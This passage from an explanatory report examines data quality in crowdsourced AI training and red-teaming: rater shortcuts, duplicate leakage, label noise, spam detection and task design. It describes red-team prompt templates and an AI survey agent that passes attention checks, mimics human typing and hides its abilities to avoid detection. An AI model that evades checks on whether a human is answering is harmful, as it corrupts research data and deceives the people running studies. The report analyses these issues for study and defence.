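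A shared shortcut does something different. Suppose that 40 percent of careful raters prefer the longer of two answers, and that 30 percent of raters always choose the longer one without reading. Its observed share is now

(1 − s)·p + s = 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 = 0.58

The answer that most careful raters rejected has won. This happens whenever s is greater than (0.5 − p)/(1 − p). In this example the threshold is one rater in six, and it would fall to one in 11 if careful raters were split 45 to 55. If the same 30 percent had answered at random, the longer answer would have received 0.43 of the votes and lost.

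Buying more ratings narrows the interval around 0.58, which makes the requester more confident in the wrong winner. Taking the majority vote of three of these raters on each pair raises the longer answer's win rate to 62 percent.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) considers a reward signal in which some noise remains no matter how much the developer pays. It shows that if the noise averages to zero, the cheapest annotations are the best buy, because quantity makes up for quality. Averaging can't remove a consistent bias, however, so the economic case for cheap, careless raters depends on their errors canceling out.

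### Near-copies on both sides of a split

Developers normally divide a dataset into one part for training a model and another for testing it. A random split doesn't keep these parts independent when the dataset contains near-duplicates. If 80 percent of entries go into training, a test entry with one near-copy has an 80 percent chance of having that copy in the training data. With three near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the training data rises to 99.2 percent. A test entry from a template used for 400 items is practically certain to have a near-copy there.

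The model can then score well on part of the test by using memorized training examples. In the next example, a fifth of the test items have near-copies in the training data.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on new items | 70% | 72% |
| Correct on near-copies | 95% | 75% |
| Reported score | 75.0% | 72.6% |

The leak ranks the weaker model first, as a wrong answer key can. It also makes Model A's score five points higher than it would be on new items alone.

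*SEDD* (2025), which presents a fast method for finding duplicates, cites earlier work showing that overlap between training and test data inflates test scores. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives the usual advice to remove duplicates before splitting the data.

That advice is sound but doesn't go far enough for crowdsourced data, because two entries can share a formula without sharing much wording. A stricter method keeps everything by one writer, or from one template, on the same side of the split. Geva, Goldberg and Berant found that splitting by writer made a large difference on OpenBookQA. A random split is still right for a model that will only handle text by the same writers, but few developers are in that position.

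### What duplicates do to trained models

Most experiments on duplicates use web text, which models learn from before they see any instructions or preference data. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues ran some of the most controlled ones for *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run with repetition, 90 percent of the training text was new and 10 percent came from a smaller pool of repeated documents. The amount of repeated text stayed the same, but the number of times each document was repeated varied. For example, a tenth of the training text can be 1 percent of the corpus shown ten times or 0.01 percent shown a thousand times.

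The worst setting for each model raised its error on new text by 1.0 to 4.2 percent. The increase usually peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, about 155 for the largest model and 1,400 for the smallest. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simple regression, where a model with limited capacity loses some accuracy on new data by fitting the repeated examples.

An increase in error of a few percent matters because error falls slowly as developers spend more on computing. At the worst repetition setting, the largest model did only as well as a model trained on unrepeated text with two-thirds of the computation. That estimate comes from a curve fitted to six training runs, and even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards. The repeats were also exact copies, unlike entries made from the insult template. The paper cites earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues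 in which repeating a whole corpus up to about four times did almost no harm.

Experiments that remove duplicates give mixed results. *Primus* (2025) cut 1.21 billion tokens of web text about cybersecurity to 0.23 billion by removing duplicates, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result and, separately, on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the original. The model trained on the text without duplicates did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. This shows that variety helps when the amount of training is fixed, but not that the full 1.21 billion tokens would have trained a worse model.

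In other cases, duplicates did little harm. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that removing near-duplicate web pages generally improved models across languages, but made little or no difference in some. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing whole near-duplicate documents from a collection of educational pages lowered the average benchmark score from 51.89 to 51.51. Removing repeated passages inside documents raised it to about 52.9. Differences this small may be partly chance, but they give no reason to think that deleting every near-copy always helps.

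*Benchmark Shadows* (2026) studies repeated prompts, which are closer to crowdworkers' templates. Removing the repeated prompts consistently improved results on tasks that combined text with images or tested instruction-following, but hardly changed scores on general language benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the general benchmarks could have concluded that the repetition was harmless.

### What wrong labels do to trained models

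Researchers usually simulate careless rating by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some comparisons. A random click agrees with the careful choice half the time, so if 30 percent of answers are random, this is equivalent to swapping about 15 percent of the labels.

Reward models can tolerate that much noise well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found no loss of performance until 30 to 40 percent of labels were wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10 percent of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and one of the two models tested stayed above 61 percent accuracy with up to 30 percent swapped. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels in 300,000 simulated comparisons. The trend under study kept its shape but fit the data a little less closely, and the paper suggests that more comparisons would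 average out the noise.

Accuracy can hide part of the damage because it measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping about 16 percent of labels halved the average gap in scores for one model, and swapping about 33 percent halved it for the other. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. The paper takes this as a sign that models rely on surface cues when labels are noisy. The 0.39 correlation is hard to interpret, because labels swapped half the time contain no information about what people preferred, so the model can't have learned from the raters to favor longer responses.

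Wrong labels seem to do more harm to methods that skip the reward model. One such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a language model directly on the comparisons. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and the similar method SimPO lost performance fastest as the share of wrong labels rose. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) also reports that DPO gets steadily worse. It introduces a version of DPO that estimates how reliable each comparison is and can reverse those that the model strongly contradicts. With 10 to 30 percent of labels swapped, this version did better than ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

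That repair works because most labels are right and the wrong ones don't follow a common rule. A model that initially treats the labels as correct learns roughly the right preferences, and the swapped labels then stand out. If many raters share a shortcut, the model may learn it from the start and begin to treat the careful raters' labels as errors.

The earlier numbers show how this happens. Reward models typically use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first:

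score difference = log [q / (1 − q)]

Here q is the observed preference. When random answers lower q from 0.70 to 0.64, the score difference falls from 0.85 to 0.58, but the better response still scores higher. When raters who always favour length raise q for the longer response from 0.40 to 0.58, the difference changes from −0.41 to +0.32. Over many examples the random answers cancel out, but choices based on length keep pushing the model towards longer responses, and it can apply that preference to responses no one has rated.

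*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this argument about raters whose condition affects their judgment, such as a group working under the same pressures. The shift may be small for any one pair, but a model trained to earn high scores can make it more visible. The argument is theoretical, but the growth in answer length that Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured is a practical example of the same process.

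A consistent error can be less harmful than a random one. When requesters ask how strongly a rater prefers a response, some raters always answer one step too high or too low. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats this as a milder problem than arbitrary labels because strong preferences remain relatively strong. The most harmful errors are consistent and also change which response wins.

Some rankings have also stayed stable despite weak raters. For *Spot The Bot* (2020), people read conversations and judged whether each participant was a human or a chatbot. In one of the three sets of conversations, almost 23 percent of the raters were right less than half the time, below the average for random guessing. Removing everyone who scored below 75 percent left the ranking of the chatbots stable.

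## Detecting low-effort work

In that chatbot study, the researchers could identify weak raters because they knew which participants were human. Requesters usually have no known answers to check against, so they have to infer low effort from the submitted text, a few planted questions, workers' behaviour during the task, or how workers' answers compare with other people's. A method's hit rate is the share of low-effort workers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of careful workers it flags.

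### Text similarity

A simple measure of similarity divides the number of words that two entries share by the number of different words in both together:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two harmless versions of the 2022 insult template are "tell me an insulting term for lawyers that starts with a B" and the same request with "plumbers" and "C". Each has 12 different words, and they share ten of the 14 words that appear in either, an overlap of 0.71. A stricter version compares three-word sequences. Each request has ten of these, but three contain the occupation and one contains the letter, so only six match. That is six of the 14 sequences that appear in either request, an overlap of 0.43.

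| Pair of entries | Shared words | Shared three-word sequences | Identical with slots masked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The template with "lawyers" and "B", and with "plumbers" and "C" | 0.71 | 0.43 | Yes |
| The template with "plumbers" and "C", and "What's a rude word for plumbers beginning with C?" | 0.31 | 0 | No |
| "Is it safe to give honey to a baby?" and the same question about aspirin | 0.78 | 0.40 | Yes |

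The honey and aspirin questions test different medical facts, and a developer may well want both, but they score about the same as the two insults. The reworded insult scores low but adds nothing new. No cutoff on either measure would keep the useful pair and catch both of the other pairs.

Masking replaces whatever fills a template's slots with a placeholder. If a requester changes every group of people to GROUP and every standalone letter to LETTER, the 1,040 insult requests from the earlier calculation become one sentence repeated 1,040 times. A requester who doesn't know the template can line up one worker's entries and keep only the words that appear in nearly all of them. Masking makes a template easy to count, but it doesn't catch rewording, and it treats the honey and aspirin questions as the same.

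Clustering texts by meaning can catch reworded templates. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a program groups the similar lists. Ganguli and colleagues mapped their red-team attempts this way and found a cluster of 916 that tried to obtain personal information. The map can't show whether those were 916 different ideas or variations on a few templates, because inventive attacks on a topic sit near repetitive ones. The researchers also embedded whole transcripts, including the assistant's replies, but a search for templates would work better on the workers' messages alone.

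Requesters should calculate their chosen measure for each worker as well as for the whole dataset. Suppose one worker contributes 100 of 10,000 entries and makes 40 of them from a template. Those 40 form 780 pairs, which is less than 0.002 percent of all pairs in the dataset but 16 percent of the pairs within that worker's own entries. The template is therefore much easier to detect in the worker's own average than in the dataset's.

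The comparison can also suggest the cause. Repetition within one person's work suggests a personal formula. If everyone's entries resemble one another, the requester should first check the instructions and sample questions, though a shared chatbot or one person with several accounts could produce the same pattern. Prolific workers repeat more phrases because they write more, so a fair comparison takes the same number of entries from each person.

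### Gold questions and attention checks

A gold question is one that the requester already knows the answer to and mixes in with the ordinary questions. An attention check is an easier gold question that tells workers which answer to give or asks something that anyone who read it would get right. Among the precautions that researchers reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, attention checks (61.3 percent) were almost as common as warnings about language models (67.7 percent).

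If a worker passes each check with probability r, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all k checks is r multiplied by itself k times, or r^k. The chance of failing at least one is therefore

1 − r^k

A worker who chooses at random between two labels has an r of 0.5, and three checks catch such a worker 88 percent of the time. The formula also applies to careful workers, because they sometimes make mistakes.

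| Worker | Passes each check | Fails at least 1 of 3 | Fails at least 1 of 10 | Fails at least 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random between two labels | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Skims | 90% | 27% | 65% | 3% |
| Reads carefully | 98% | 6% | 18% | 0.1% |

The last column follows the rule in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being. The study put three checks in each bundle of 30 posts and excluded a participant's labels if they failed two. This rule almost never excludes a careful worker's labels, but a worker who only skims will usually pass too.

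The formula also assumes that workers can't tell which items are checks. If they can, they may read only the checks and click through the rest, and adding more checks won't help. Workers can also spread this kind of information quickly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes social networks where people trade information on how to get into surveys and get paid.

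A gold question also needs an answer that careful people agree on. For *Open Domain Suggestion Mining* (Negi, de Rijke and Buitelaar, 2018), 50 crowdworkers judged whether each of 80 sentences was a suggestion. All of them said yes to "I recommend going for a Trabi Safari", but only 52 percent said yes to a sentence from a restaurant review that advised readers to come with a group and share a few plates. If a requester had used the restaurant sentence as a gold question, nearly half the workers would have failed, and the requester couldn't have told who had been careless. Some of them may have been, since more detailed guidelines did not reduce the disagreement, and Negi and colleagues thought workers tended to ignore or misunderstand the guidelines.

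Open-ended writing has no gold answer. A company that asks workers for new ways to mislead its chatbot can't write down the right response in advance, because an attack it already knows isn't new. It can plant a finished conversation whose correct rating it already knows and ask workers to rate it. This tests how carefully they rate, but a worker could pass every such test and still submit only insult templates instead of inventive attacks.

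### An AI agent that passes attention checks

Attention checks were designed to catch inattentive people and simple bots. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, PNAS, 2025) tested them on an AI agent that completes online surveys without human help. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. In each run it played a new person with a stated age, education and income, and remembered its earlier answers.

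Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. It passed 99.8 percent of these 6,000 trials, and its 10 errors all came on two of the checks. If every run included all 20, a requester who rejected anyone who failed even one check would have caught at most 10 of the 300 simulated people. Another question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. It also declined 97.7 percent of tasks that would have shown unusual ability, such as writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN.

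These results show that passing attention checks is no longer good evidence that a person is answering, but they don't measure how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent on a managed platform would also need a credible account history and have to evade checks on its device and behaviour over time, none of which the experiment tested. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't verify the result. PNAS rejected their reply. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

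Prolific has also funded a study of how common such agents are. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a separate test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

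Those are the best hit and false-alarm rates reported for any method here, but the test was small. The detector had no false alarms in 124 surveys, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4 percent, so the few responses flagged at the 12 companies could all be mistakes. The 125 AI surveys came from only five systems, 25 from each. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and hasn't let outside researchers test the detector. The flagged responses showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers think the flagged responses came from older, simpler bots. If so, the detector found few modern agents, either because there were few or because it missed them.

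### Time, pasting and keystrokes

A requester can also record workers' behavior in the browser, such as the time between submissions, each paste, and the rhythm of typing and correcting. Using these signals doesn't require a known right answer, so they work for writing tasks as well as ratings.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot answers named unusually fast completion as a sign. The paper calls speed a robust indicator of low effort, whether or not a chatbot was involved, and considers it grounds for exclusion. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (Ba, Mancenido and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious. It notes that people can do well in relatively little time, and it uses time only as supporting evidence.

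The caution seems right except for extremely fast times. Nobody can read two 500-word responses in ten seconds, so a worker who rates them that fast has not read them. But a worker who is fast and still has time to read may just be practiced. Somebody on their 600th red-team attempt should be faster than a newcomer, and in Ho and colleagues' handwriting task, people who spent longer did no better. Rejecting the fastest 5 percent of workers is an even worse rule, because it always rejects somebody, including when everyone works carefully. Slow times are also weak evidence of care, as Karpinska and colleagues' story raters showed.

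Pasting is a stronger signal but produces many false alarms. In a July 2023 study on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues found that 53 percent of workers had copied and pasted text. Their classifier labelled 55 percent of these workers' summaries as machine-written, but only 9 percent of the others. If the classifier was right, flagging pasted text would have caught about 87 percent of the machine-written summaries, but also about 36 percent of the human ones. Nearly half of the flagged summaries would have been written by people, some of whom may have drafted them in another program first.

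Disabling paste removes this signal, so a requester has to choose between preventing the behaviour and observing it. Veselovsky and colleagues point this out, and also noted in 2023 that new tools let people call a language model just by selecting text. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* flagged participants who selected and copied text from an item. This catches some people who take the question to a chatbot, but also anyone who copies an unfamiliar word to look it up.

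Keystroke records can distinguish someone who composes a sentence, with pauses and deletions, from someone who copies it out from another screen. They would not have caught Westwood's agent, which was designed to type one key at a time with plausible typos, move the mouse like a person and wait for realistic reading times. Keystroke records also include text that workers never meant to submit, such as deleted sentences. Screenshots of workers' desktops, which at least one company has used to check for chatbot use, can include private messages. A requester who only wants to detect pasting can store just the number and length of pastes.

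Researchers sometimes blame bad data on the wrong cause. Litman told the Association for Psychological Science that respondents who looked like bots had turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little or no English and wanted the money. They may have been ineligible for the surveys, and their answers may have been useless, but a bot filter would mislabel them. It could also flag eligible workers whose English is awkward.

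### Estimating answers and errors together

When several workers answer each item, a requester can look for those who disagree with the rest. But a simple measure of agreement such as kappa isn't enough. Ba and colleagues cite earlier work showing that spammers can inflate it, because workers who always click the same button agree with one another.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates the right answers and each worker's error rates together. It alternates between using the current answers to estimate the error rates and using the error rates to improve the answers. For example, if three workers label four chatbot replies and one of them, Cal, clicks "harmful" every time, the method can estimate how often Cal mislabels harmless replies.

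| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Harmful | Safe |
| 3 | Harmful | Safe | Harmful | Harmful |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Harmful | Safe |

The method can start from the majority answers, under which replies 1 and 3 are harmful. It then counts how often each worker said "harmful" for each kind of reply. With so few replies, it helps to add one to every count so that no probability is zero. Ana labelled both harmful replies "harmful", so her rate for harmful replies is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3/4.

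| Worker | Says "harmful" when the reply is harmful | Says "harmful" when the reply is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Cal | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The next step uses these rates to reconsider each answer. Half the replies currently count as harmful, so both possibilities start at 1/2. For reply 3, where Ana and Cal said "harmful" and Ben said "safe", the method multiplies the probabilities of those three labels:

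If harmful: 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.141

If safe: 1/2 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.070

The reply is therefore twice as likely to be harmful as safe, a probability of 67 percent. Cal contributes 3/4 to both lines, so his vote makes no difference. That reduces the 2–1 majority to a disagreement between Ana and Ben, and Ana's label carries more weight because her estimated error rates are lower. In the next round, the method recalculates everyone's error rates, counting reply 3 as two-thirds harmful and one-third safe. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing much. Each error rate here depends on only two replies, so real applications need far more than four items.

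MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, describes guessing more directly. As Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues explain in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), the model assumes that each worker either gives the true answer, with probability θ, or ignores the item and picks from a personal set of habits, ζ. The chance that a worker gives answer l is then

- θ + (1 − θ)·ζ(l) if l is the true answer
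- (1 − θ)·ζ(l) if it is not

A worker who knows the answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise guesses evenly between two labels is right 80 percent of the time. Here θ is the probability that a worker knows the answer, and ζ is how the worker's guesses are spread across the labels. Cal, who labels almost everything "harmful", has a θ near zero and a ζ that puts all its weight on "harmful". A requester can score each worker by θ and remove those with the lowest scores.

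### When most workers share the shortcut

Now suppose Ben gets tired and also starts clicking "harmful" every time. The majority answer for all four replies becomes "harmful". Ben and Cal always match it, while Ana, the only one still reading, appears to get half the replies wrong. Dawid and Skene's method starts with every reply marked "harmful", so later rounds have no basis for correcting the answers. MACE has the same problem because it uses only the labels, and the simplest explanation for them is that Ben and Cal are competent.

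Fleisig and colleagues saw this happen with simulated spammers who always gave a dataset's most common answer. On one dataset, MACE identified all of them. The other dataset was a survey in which most questions had the same most common answer. There, the spammers' answers exactly matched the ones MACE had estimated to be correct, so it rated them as more competent than the real respondents.

These models work much better when careless workers make unrelated mistakes. In *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* (2017), simulated spammers labelled images at random but used each label as often as the whole crowd did, so a filter that checked only the mix of labels would have missed them. But their labels didn't fit the individual images, and the paper's agreement model gave more than half of the spammers a reliability of 0.2 or less. None reached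 0.6.

The simplest way to make checks against the consensus more reliable is to leave out the rater being checked when calculating it, as *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) advises. Otherwise, a rater who made a third of the comparisons is partly being compared with their own choices. The requester can score every item from the other raters' choices, then check whether this rater tends to choose the higher-scoring item in each pair. But if the other raters take the same shortcut, leaving one of them out changes little.

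Ba and colleagues look at the order of a worker's answers, using a table of how often each answer follows another. Someone who alternates between left and right picks each side equally often, but the table shows that they switch sides every time. The method doesn't depend on what other workers do, but it misses a worker who always picks the longer response, because the side of the longer response varies from item to item.

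A third approach compares workers' answers with those the shortcut would produce. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) credits workers for information that a chatbot's answers don't already supply. If two raters agree only because both copied the same chatbot, their agreement disappears once the requester accounts for the chatbot's answers. If they still agree about which of those answers are wrong, they probably read the items. The paper reports that its measure detects low-effort cheating on real datasets. In principle a requester could account for response length in the same way, but would first have to suspect that raters were using it.

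### A test on real spammers

Most tests of these methods use simulated spam because researchers usually delete real spam. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two that had several people's answers to each item and still included known spammers. One was DICES-350, in which 123 people, 19 of them labelled as spammers, judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them labelled as spammers, answered a survey about their experiences. The spammer labels came from manual checks, behaviour and attention checks, so some may be wrong.

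The study scored everyone with MACE, average pairwise agreement, and CrowdTruth, which rewards agreement but gives less weight to ambiguous items. It then removed the lowest-scoring people, a few more at a time, and recorded how many of the 123 people in DICES-350 or the 207 in the survey each method had classified correctly. Removing no one would correctly classify about 85 percent of people in DICES-350 and 81 percent in the survey, because most aren't spammers.

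The study doesn't give separate hit and false-alarm rates, but its accuracy results set limits on them. Removing a spammer corrects one mistake, and removing anyone else creates one. If a method removes k people, of whom h are spammers, the number of correct classifications changes by

h − (k − h) = 2h − k

Accuracy therefore rises only if more than half of those removed are spammers. In the survey, accuracy never rose above its starting point, whichever method the researchers used and however many people they removed. When they removed 40 people, the true number of spammers, they caught at most 20 spammers (a hit rate of at most 50 percent) and wrongly removed at least 20 of the other 167 people (a false-alarm rate of at least 12 percent).

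Results were better on DICES-350. MACE and pairwise agreement beat removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10 percent of people, and they did best at 2 to 4 percent. But 4 percent is only about five people, so even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 spammers would have remained. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as it removed more people.

Most of the real spammers had scores and answer patterns much like everyone else's. The ones that stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. All three methods did well at detecting simulated workers who clicked at random, but pairwise agreement and CrowdTruth could not detect those who always gave the most common answer. A method tested only on random spam may therefore look much better than it is. The evidence comes from two datasets, both about subjective questions, so it doesn't show that the methods fail where items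 have clear right answers.

### Removing minority judgments

Agreement methods also remove people who read carefully and disagree. Suppose 100 raters judge a joke, and 20 of them sincerely find it harmful. If a requester removes the 10 raters who agree least with the others, and all 10 come from that group, the share who find the joke harmful falls from 20 percent to about 11. The remaining raters agree more closely, so the data look cleaner but reflect people's views less accurately.

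Fleisig and colleagues measured this effect by comparing each item's average rating after filtering with its average among non-spammers. Every method eventually moved the ratings further from the non-spammer average. In the survey, this gap changed little until the methods had removed about 5 percent of people, and then grew. Filtering also usually made the answers less varied, most of all with CrowdTruth. The researchers advise removing fewer than 5 percent of people based on their labels alone, and combining those labels with other evidence such as timing and questions with clear answers.

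The loss can matter more for safety data than the averages suggest. If only a few raters recognise a coded insult, perhaps because it targets a group they belong to, they will disagree with the majority on the items where their judgment is most useful. Before removing them, a requester can check whether they are clicking at random by using the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, or ask them what they saw in the reply.

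### Acting on a flag

A requester can leave a worker's entries out of an analysis, refuse to pay for them, or ban the worker, and each step needs stronger evidence than the one before. Leaving out a careful worker's entries wastes the fee and loses some data. Refusing payment takes away the worker's earnings and lowers their approval rating, and a ban can end their income from the platform. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* warns against penalising workers on unreliable signals, and none of the methods above is reliable enough to justify a ban by itself.

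Combining signals helps if they fail for different reasons. A worker who repeats one masked sentence 40 times, submits an entry every 20 seconds and fails two clear gold questions has probably not made an effort. Short completion times and many pastes together are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person who drafts answers in another program will show both. Reading a sample of the entries can often show whether the worker made an effort, and asking the worker for an explanation may reveal that the instructions caused the pattern.

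## Designing tasks and pay so that shortcuts do not pay

A requester who can't reliably tell who took a shortcut can still make shortcuts less worthwhile by reducing the time they save, lowering their chance of being accepted, or increasing what workers lose if they are rejected. In the earlier invented example, where a rejected worker lost only the fee, changing the task so that the template took 25 minutes instead of ten would raise the chance of acceptance needed to make it worthwhile from 33 to 83 percent. Every such change has a drawback, and most leave room for a new shortcut.

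### Making the shortcut slower

Kittur, Chi and Suh asked workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles in two experiments (*Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, 2008). In the first, workers also wrote down what improvements each article needed, and nearly half of the responses were useless. In the second, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and give keywords for its contents before rating it. Useless responses fell to a few percent, and the ratings came closer to those of experienced Wikipedia editors.

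The requester can check a count, so an invented one is less likely to pass. The questions probably help more by reducing the time that faking saves. A worker who has counted an article's sections and chosen keywords has already done much of the reading that an honest rating needs. The two versions ran as separate experiments and differed in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show which question was responsible.

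With this design, the requester pays for counting that nobody needs. A worker can still count honestly and then rate at random, and a chatbot can now supply the counts and keywords in seconds.

Another way to make a template harder to reuse is to forbid the words it depends on. The idea comes from the ESP Game, which von Ahn and Dabbish described in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Two strangers saw the same picture and typed words until they both typed the same one, which became a label for the picture. Once players had agreed on a label, the game could list it as a "taboo" word for that picture, and later pairs had to find another. Without this rule, later pairs would have kept labelling a picture of a dog "dog".

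Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to paid writing in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity and Model Robustness*. Their workers wrote requests like those people make to a digital assistant. After each round, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the requests, found the words it relied on most and banned them in the next round. The later requests were more varied. Standard models did much worse on test sets made from them, but training on them made models more robust.

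Banning words works best where the requester wants many wordings of one meaning. It does less for red teaming. If Anthropic had banned "insulting" and "term", a worker could have asked for "a rude word for X that starts with a Y" and kept all 1,040 combinations of group and letter. The students who wrote *OCNLI* did much the same, turning to "only" when their use of negative words was limited. Bans also make honest writing harder, since some words have no natural substitute, and the requester has to add to the list every round.

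### Assigning the attack

In the insult template, the worker decided what went into the slots. In *STAR*, a red-teaming project at Google, a program made that decision (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). It generated instructions for each conversation by combining a rule for the chatbot to break, a low, medium or high level of hostility, and a type of use, such as entertainment or looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group by race, gender or both. Workers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before starting. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 of these conversations, which averaged about 16 turns.

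Weidinger and colleagues tested how widely the STAR conversations ranged by mixing a sample of them with conversations from three other sources: Anthropic's 2022 dataset, a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, and real users' complaints. A program then sorted the mixture into 20 clusters by meaning. The three largest clusters held 56 percent of the STAR conversations, 52 percent of Anthropic's and 43 percent of DEF CON's, so assigned attacks were no more spread out than freely chosen ones.

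The largest STAR clusters covered gender bias, racism and medicine, as the instructions had asked. Anthropic's largest clusters covered crime, explicit fiction and requests for help with malicious acts, which its instructions had not singled out. Weidinger and colleagues conclude only that their method gives control over the target without extra clustering. They acknowledge that they compared existing datasets and did not run a controlled experiment. The clusters group conversations by subject, so they can't show whether somebody used the same sentence for every conversation about medicine.

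Instructions like these take effort to follow. Weidinger and colleagues limited instructions to five elements because of the mental load, and they warn that specialists may find it harder to apply their expertise. Each new element can also multiply the number of conversations a requester needs. For example, eight groups, three levels of hostility and four types of use make 96 combinations, so collecting 20 conversations for each requires 1,920 conversations.

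The new shortcut is to send the chatbot the assignment almost word for word. A worker told to elicit a stereotype about a given group for entertainment can ask for "a funny stereotype about" that group, then repeat the request for the next group. The requester ends up with near-duplicate prompts spread evenly across the groups.

In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the attacks. The model first listed dangerous activities, text formats and regions of the world, then combined them into 3,269 prompts. These contained 41 regional keywords per 100 prompts, compared with 1.6 in Anthropic's dataset, but Anthropic's workers had not been asked to mention regions. The researchers judged 92.5 percent of a sample of 120 prompts good enough to use. These figures describe coverage and quality, not how often the prompts made a model misbehave.

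The model repeated itself even though doing so saved it no effort. Five of the 26 regions on its list made up 53.4 percent of all the regions mentioned, though part of that may come from the counting, since a search for "Europe" also finds "Eastern Europe". How-to guides appeared in 5 percent of the prompts, while 13 other formats appeared once each. The model often ignored the assigned format and began with "how to get away with". It probably picked up the phrase from the researchers' instructions, which asked for prompts about "committing or getting away with" each activity. Crowdworkers pick up phrases from sample questions in much the same way.

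Generating attacks this way takes computing time and some skill in writing prompts. Radharapu and colleagues add that it can miss new types of attack, and that people are still needed for rare ones. It also moves the opportunity for a shortcut from the writer to the reviewer, who is normally supposed to remove bad entries from the model's lists but can save time by approving them unread. The researchers deliberately left the lists unedited for their demonstration. The dangerous activities included circuses and landfills, and one of the formats was a stray sentence in which the model introduced more examples.

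### Changing how people write examples

Requesters can also change what workers see on the screen. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of collecting natural language inference data, the kind of data in which "nobody" and "sleeping" had given away the answer. Each yielded 8,500 training examples. The right-hand column shows a shortcut workers could take in each version, and the paper's randomly chosen examples illustrate several of these shortcuts.

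| Version | What annotators did | An easy way through |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Wrote three sentences about a given sentence | The usual recipes |
| Paragraph | Did the same for a whole paragraph | Change one detail, such as a year |
| Edit the premise | Edited three copies of the given sentence | Replace one word with its opposite |
| Edit another sentence | Edited three copies of a similar sentence | Keep most of the wording |
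| Contrast | Wrote sentences that were true, or false, of one text but not of a similar one | Mention one detail that the texts don't share |

All four new versions weakened the link between particular words and labels. Editing the premise almost removed the link between negative words and contradictions without creating a strong new clue. This would be a clear success if the goal were to build a fair test.

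Bowman and colleagues mainly wanted better training data, but none of their new versions provided it. They trained models on each set and then on eight other language tasks. The baseline examples helped, and they reliably gave better results than the new versions. The adversarial examples from *Adversarial NLI* did not beat the baseline either. Removing the visible traces of a shortcut evidently doesn't make the examples more useful for every purpose.

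The new versions didn't save time, although pre-filled boxes were supposed to. Annotators took three to four minutes per item in every version, even with paragraphs, which were nearly three times as long as the single sentences. They may have read only the part of a paragraph they needed. The contrast version took as long as the others but produced two examples per item instead of three.

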